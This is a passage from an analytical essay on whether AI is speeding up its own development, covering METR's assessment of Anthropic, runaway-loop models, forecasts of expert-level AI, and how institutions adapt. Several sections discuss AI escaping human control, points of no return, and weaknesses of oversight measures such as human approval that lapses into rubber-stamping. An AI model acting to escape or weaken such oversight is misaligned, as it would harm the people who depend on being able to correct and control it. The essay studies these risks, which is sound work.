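The loop affects algorithms first, because an AI system can test a better training method much sooner than anyone can build a chip factory. It therefore matters how much of AI's recent progress came from algorithms and how much from larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

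Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a training run that needs 600 chips one year would need 100 the next. Cunningham and colleagues cite a narrower measure, in which the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. This measure leaves out improvements that appear only in large models or only after the later stages of training, so it probably understates the total.

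Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both of his statements can be true if chips matter mainly for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, rather than for the final training run. In that case, the dominance of algorithms doesn't show that the loop could continue without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues similarly observe that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

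### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the evidence on these questions is inside the companies. The most detailed outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment but did get free use of Anthropic's models.

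According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the report, METR could see test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds private benchmarks to public ones. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Since then they have risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic gained about as much in one year as in the previous two. The company itself had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher, Infobae explains, because it includes newer models that the public hasn't seen. There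 are three of these, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

After considering the rest of its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on compute. Its members still disagree about parts of the evidence, but most came to accept the doubling.

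METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It also found no significant limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of these possible limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable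 ground for secrecy if the speed-up is dangerous, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgment, as METR says.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of its research progress. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its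 threshold. The benchmark scores alone could not have shown whether the pace had doubled, because the confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

### Whether the pace really doubled

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the scores differently, and Rodriguez considers his interpretation the strongest objection. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

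Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview partly supports this interpretation. In April the company said that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. It had interviewed the people involved to confirm this, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*. So a noticeable part of the year's improvement apparently came with little help from AI.

The unreleased models are evidence on the other side. Mowshowitz thinks the later internal models rule out the possibility that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate, which he says someone could still argue from the public models alone. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says METR did not rely mainly on the benchmark scores, which were the part of the analysis that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

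The measured speed-up also depends on which developers are counted. Bot Mutiny reports that it was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving ahead because the rivals have already shown what is possible. If so, its growth after October 2025 is weaker evidence of how fast the frontier can move. Alternatively, its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case its earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do.

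METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, but Rodriguez says nearly all of them gave a figure around two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced. Gregory Lewis objects that the index has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" holds only on the scale Anthropic uses, and neither check resolves this. Both checks also concern work that is easy to grade. Naam's figures from Google and OpenAI show agents succeeding on much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks predict, which is a reason not to assume that less tidy work has sped up equally.

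AI seems likely to be speeding up development at Anthropic, since even the sceptical estimates put the speedup at a factor of 1.4. METR's best guess is a factor of two, based partly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

### How much of the work AI does

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. If Anthropic is working twice as fast as before, and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, then without AI the company would be working about 1.2 times as fast as before.

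Part of the case for this is that the scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude had become able to write code on its own for hours. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so the timing is weaker evidence. METR's 80% figure applies to October 2026, after AI had taken over more of the work.

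Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates of AI's help. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In the ten-day project, for example, a twelvefold gain on half the work made the whole project less than twice as fast.

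METR has reason to distrust such answers, because its experiments with software developers had shown that self-reported speed-ups can be quite unreliable. But by February 2026 those experiments had a problem too, which METR described in an update. The study may be missing the developers and tasks that AI helps most, so the true gain could be much higher than the measured one.

Other estimates fall in between. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In July, after Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone probably made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. His argument rests on standard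 economic assumptions about how people shift their effort towards work that now takes less time. The same collection includes a warning against using the amount of code to measure productivity, because roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in one benchmark would not have been good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

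If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and contributed nothing to the rest, the company would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Most of a doubling would have to come from helping people with the other 74%. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. One researcher described promising directions that emerged only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. The 26% figure could also exaggerate AI's importance if the tasks AI leads are the routine ones. McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

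*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would reduce this uncertainty. It points out that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and reveal little about how well AI chooses research ideas or how hard it is to fit AI into a working team. It recommends that companies record how researchers spend their time, how the company splits its spending between staff and machines, and which high-stakes decisions AI systems help to make. Each measure can mislead on its own. For instance, machines' share of spending rises when chips become more expensive, even if AI does no more of the work. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments or auditors, so that more people could check claims like METR's without the methods behind them being published.

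### From a doubled pace to a runaway loop

Some readers of the METR report see the start of a runaway loop. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Rodriguez describes how the time needed for two years of progress could shrink from one year to six months, then to three months, then to six weeks. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier because of the report.

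Doubling the pace is not enough to produce that sequence. In the growth model, a tool that gives research a one-time doubling in productivity doubles c and leaves λ and β unchanged. In the example where progress fades, this shortens the doubling times from 12, 17, 24 and 34 months to 6, 8.5, 12 and 17 months, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before.

In a runaway loop, AI development would keep accelerating as the models improve, even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Neither Anthropic's record nor METR's failure to find a bottleneck tests for it. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period its record covers. A company can also avoid a chip shortage for a year by buying more chips, so the lack of a shortage shows little about what its AI could achieve with a fixed supply.

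Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI is to this condition. They calculated that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements. Based on the gains engineers report, they estimated that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. A model ten points better would make research 2.4 times as productive at that rate, compared with four times at 15%. They concluded that AI is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration now.

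The paper's estimate is too rough to be very reassuring. The paper stresses the vast uncertainty in both the data and the model, says that the return has recently been rising, and doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. It also predates METR's report. Its first version was out by July, and the version with these figures is dated 15 September. The uplift figures it uses have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's polls, and those polls could even support the opposite conclusion. If productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, and the newer model scored no more than about five points higher, the return was at least 15% a point (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). But feeling twice as productive is poor evidence that the company's research productivity has doubled.

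The paper and the METR report disagree less than the reactions to them do. Tom Cunningham, the paper's lead author, works at METR, and METR concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration but did not say that a runaway loop had begun. The reported rise in Claude's share of research, from under 1% to 26% in six months, makes that risk hard to dismiss. In the model, *a* rises as AI takes over more of the work, so a loop that is too weak to run away today could become strong enough later. But Claude's share may not keep rising at the same rate, because the last tasks left may be the hardest to automate.

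Even a loop that crosses the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop's strength to change over time, so a spurt of growth could end when data, chips or good ideas run short. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI systems against benchmarks, from the broad ones that affect the rest of the world. Narrow abilities could improve much faster than broad ones. The speed premise therefore depends on whether the skills needed to escape human control are narrow or broad. Breaking into computers is a narrower skill than running a business.

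The speed premise can hold without a runaway loop. An ability that was six years away at the old pace would be three years away if the pace permanently doubled, and a little over four years away if it rose to 1.4 times its old level. Applying either factor to the latest time-horizon trend would count some of the speed-up twice, because METR's November estimate of a doubling time of about 3.6 months is based partly on models built during the acceleration.

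## When forecasters expect AI to surpass human experts

Several groups have used evidence of this kind to estimate when AI will outdo human experts. In November 2026, one group gave roughly even odds of this happening before 2028. Six months earlier, the median forecast from a large panel of experts was 2050. The two groups were predicting slightly different things, but most of the gap comes from disagreement about how AI will develop.

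### Two ways to make a forecast

An extrapolation starts with something measurable, assumes a rate of growth, and works out when the trend will reach a level that the forecaster has chosen as the milestone. With METR's time horizons, the calculation is

wait = d × log₂(M ÷ H),

where H is the present horizon, M is the horizon that counts as the milestone, and d is the doubling time. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026. The doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months are METR's newer and older estimates, and 12 months is an invented slowdown.

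| Milestone | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two working weeks) | early 2027 | autumn 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | spring 2033 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | mid-2029 | spring 2032 | summer 2036 |

The choice of milestone matters more when growth is slow. Moving from the top row to the bottom one adds eight doublings, which take less than two and a half years at the fastest pace and eight years at the slowest.

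Nobody knows which row corresponds to replacing an expert. Ajeya Cotra of METR, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), gives a reason to think the top row might nearly be enough. Most big projects consist of shorter tasks divided among a team, so AI agents that dependably handle 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

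Other extrapolations use computing power. The most influential is a 2020 model called Biological Anchors, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. The model estimated when AI developers would have as much computing power as the human brain, among other comparisons, and its median date was about 2050. Modest changes to its assumptions about the brain move that date by decades.

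The alternative is to survey people, which usually means reporting the median of the probabilities or dates they give. Respondents can allow for things that a trend line leaves out, such as new laws or a shortage of training data, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job.

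Forecasting websites such as Metaculus continuously collect predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Such sites need a milestone that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

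### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within 2027. One of them explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median was already 2028. Others on the team had later medians, and for them the scenario was closer to a future in which progress is faster than in 80% of the possibilities.

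By late 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate had slipped to about 2030. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as vindication and wrote that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's summer update moved its dates slightly earlier again.

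The large change came on 10 November, with Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast two milestones:

- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The authors give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

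Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

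They then extended several recent trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The trend in how much staff say AI multiplies their productivity points to mid-2028. Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks point to late 2027. The trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing what to investigate, points to July or September 2027. They also ran their own simulation of AI progress many times and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date in those runs was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

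These results support each other less than they seem to, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it. If Ord's estimate of a 1.4-fold speed-up is closer to the truth, a different set of simulations would fit the evidence, and they would show slower progress. The simulation had also just given less than a 4% chance to what Lifland and colleagues now believe happened, which is a reason to doubt its forecast for the following year. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. They also warn that they published in a hurry and may have made mistakes.

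Mowshowitz has long expected fast progress, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline expectation. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

### The panel that said 2050

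The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It asks the same questions of members of the public and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

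Panellists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that a commercially available AI system outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile, measured by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AI will surpass human experts before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Because these dates leave out the 20% chance that the milestone isn't reached this century, the experts' overall probability is roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and it passes 50% in the late 2050s.

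The panel's shorter-range answers suggest that it expected progress to slow. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030. Taking until 2030 would mean 2.4 doublings of at least 18 months each, compared with less than seven months each in METR's 2019–2025 trend. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

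The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

### Different milestones or different beliefs

| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's easier criteria | about 2033 |
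| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

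A superhuman AI researcher is a much narrower milestone than AGI as the panel defines it. Someone could expect one in 2028 and still think AI will take decades to outperform good lawyers, architects and all other desk workers. Lifland and colleagues expect a shorter wait because they think a superhuman AI researcher would quickly produce better AI. The expected gap between the two milestones therefore depends on how likely a forecaster thinks this runaway loop is.

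Top-expert-dominating AI is a closer match to the panel's AGI, and it demands more ability, since it has to beat the best experts rather than the 90th percentile. The panel adds conditions on price, availability and general agreement. These might delay the date by some years, especially if firms are slow to adopt new AI, but they can't plausibly explain a two-decade gap, so the two groups must have different beliefs about AI progress.

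Some of that difference may come from timing, since only the last three rows of the table date from after METR's report. But the autumn's evidence moved Lifland's median for his own milestone by only about three years, and the same shift would move the panel's date from 2050 to 2047. Panellists may also have allowed for regulation or war, whereas Lifland and colleagues excluded any major deliberate slowdown.

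A panel's median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of at least 81% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less.

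Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) avoids the problem of differing definitions by comparing how the company's staff and the American public answered the same question in August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve.

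### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of expert-level AI before it arrives, but many forecasters also made predictions about nearer events. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

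Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of this happening so early (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, even though he expected faster progress than most.

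People who measure AI made similar mistakes. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March she thought it would be over 100 hours, far beyond what METR can reliably measure. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

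*AI 2027* predicted faster AI progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. For example, they had expected the best model to score 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. Revenue, however, exceeded the forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

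How much AI speeds up AI research, the most important number for a runaway loop, was also the furthest behind. The newsletter Second Thoughts put it at 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted. Nine months after the February grading, Lifland and colleagues judged it to be five months ahead of the scenario. AI may well have become much more useful to researchers in between. But the February grade was low mainly because its authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so revised estimates of the past can change this measure as much as new progress can.

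Older forecasts of human-level AI often put it much too early. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years after the date of their forecast. The study used limited data, but the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050 also fall within that range, at 21 and 24 years away.

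The recent record gives good reason to think the panel's dates are too late. It doesn't show by how much, because most of the achievements that forecasters badly underestimated had answers a person or a computer could check, while the panel's milestone covers every desk job. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none.

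### Whether forecasters select themselves

People who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to study it, work at an AI company or forecast its progress for a living. A survey of them may therefore produce early dates even if none of them reasons badly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world whose premises remain hotly contested. Two of the people it quotes, Cotra and the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Money may also influence forecasts. Marcus called scenarios such as *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for companies that need investors to believe AGI is near.

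Over the past 18 months, the insiders' forecasts were more accurate than those of the superforecasters, who earned their reputations on other subjects. If selection fully explained the insiders' forecasts, they should have been far too fast. This is limited evidence in the insiders' favour, because anyone who always predicts rapid progress will seem accurate when progress is rapid. Kokotajlo's 2025 revision is better evidence. He moved his predicted dates later when he thought progress was falling short, so he isn't simply attached to early dates, even if he now thinks the revision was a mistake.

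A more serious problem is that the insiders' forecasts aren't independent. Many of them changed their dates in November after reading the same heavily redacted METR report. If the report is wrong, they are probably all wrong in the same direction. According to Mother Jones, Cotra herself told readers that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

### From expert-level AI to loss of control

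Weighting the panel and the AI Futures Project equally gives about a 25% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. This uses 50%, the middle of the Project's range, and assumes that the panel would give so early a date almost no chance. The panel's recent misses are a reason to raise the estimate, but it should stay below 50% because the Project depends on one report. The forecasts make it reasonable to plan for the speed premise being true within a few years, though they don't establish that it will be.

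The speed premise concerns AI that could escape human control, which is different from all of these milestones. AI could gain that ability before reaching any of them. Sarma and colleagues warn that systems well short of AGI might be dangerous in areas such as hacking. The ability could also come later than expected if companies keep very capable systems on closely guarded computers.

An AI's ability to escape also doesn't mean that people have lost control. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the date when AI can do all AI research, the point of no return, and the date of a visible takeover. He puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below even, but calls passing the point of no return that year realistic but unlikely. Lifland is more worried, and fears that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months.

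Events between those dates depend partly on governments, markets and public opinion, which forecasters have predicted less accurately than technical progress. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

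## How people, firms and governments adapt, and how long it takes

Forecasts of AI capabilities can't show whether AI is outpacing adaptation without an estimate of how long people take to respond. That response time is the sum of the delays of everyone who has to act. Take again the bank whose customers' voices software can imitate. The bank has to notice that criminals are stealing money and work out how they do it. Its managers have to agree on a response, such as ringing customers back on a number the bank already holds, and introduce it at every branch. If the criminals then learn to redirect the calls, the bank has to correct its response, and it hasn't finished adapting until the corrected version works.

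*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes these stages as a cycle that society has to keep repeating. Society assesses the risks and the possible responses, then implements some of those responses and measures whether they work.

Speeding up one stage of a response saves at most the time that stage used to take. If noticing a problem takes two months and agreeing on a response takes three years, noticing it instantly shortens the total by about 5%. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. They say known responses go unused because the people who would have to act may not all know about them, their organisations may lack the money or skills, or several countries may need to act together.

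### A company that doubled its output in ten months

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows an unnamed medium-sized software company as it reorganised around AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted) per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

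The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The announcement changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, kept rising as they gained experience, and had roughly doubled after nine months.

Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To allow for this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output 46% by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt, and two other statistical methods gave smaller and weaker results.

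As a rough estimate, then, a skilled worker takes nine months to get the full benefit of a new AI tool in favourable conditions. This company paid for unlimited use and encouraged experiments, and its developers stayed in the same occupation. A programmer who had to retrain as a nurse would typically need two to four years.

Older software slowed adaptation to AI. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code projects created since 2022, but in older projects the estimated gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. Many banks and government departments run on software written long before 2022.

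The company had more trouble adapting its code review. Pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

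He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures don't capture outages, hidden defects or code that nobody at the company still understands. It is too early to say whether the company has adapted or has postponed some of the problems.

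The software industry hasn't agreed on how AI should change code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains, and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. StrongDM, a company in the first camp, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

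### Five years to regulate AI in Europe

Legislatures usually take longer than companies because more people have to agree. The European Union's AI Act shows how the stages add up.

| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on its main terms | 31 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
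| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin to apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Original date for most rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants | 63 |
| December 2027 | Latest date for those high-risk rules under the postponement that the Commission proposed in November 2025 | 79 |

ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, while lawmakers were still negotiating. The proposal had said almost nothing about models that can do many different jobs, so lawmakers had to add rules for them. Those rules began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The high-risk rules ran into trouble at a later stage, when the bodies writing the technical standards that tell companies how to comply fell behind schedule.

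Governments can act much faster when they already have the necessary powers. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

Lawmakers also take a risk when they act quickly, because they may entrench measures that don't work. But if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*.

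Governments can ease the dilemma by agreeing on a response before they need it. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing plans with explicit triggers for reassessing them, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They would adjust job policies in response to observed changes in the labour market, but base safety measures on what AI systems can do, before any harm appears. Triggers move the political argument earlier, but still require someone to measure the right thing often enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

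### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish adaptation from measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them, much as climate policy distinguishes building sea walls from cutting emissions. They think society will have to rely more on adaptation as powerful models become cheaper to build. By one estimate, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

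Adaptations can be sorted by where they interrupt the path from an AI capability to harm. In one such path, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secret designs.

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' contact details private, and governments can punish offenders.
- *Defence* assumes that the criminal sends the emails anyway and tries to stop them from working. The company can train its staff to recognise them and limit access to the designs to a few people.
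- *Remedy* assumes that the theft succeeds and limits the damage. The company can keep misleading documents among the real ones, so that a buyer can't rely on what the thief is selling.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand AI more and more decisions because it seems to make them better or more cheaply. Avoidance would mean keeping AI out of high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. Defence would include human approval and strict audits. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI systems from important decision-making roles.

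These measures may be weakest when people need them most. An agency can remove an AI system only while the agency can still enforce its orders. A rule requiring human approval can stay in force after the approval has lost its value, and many reviewers at the software company studied by He and colleagues were already approving code without comment. Another defence on the list, making sure that AI systems do what people want even when nobody can supervise them, is the control problem itself. Such adaptation can give people more time and prevent smaller disasters, but they would still need to solve that problem.

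### How ready societies are

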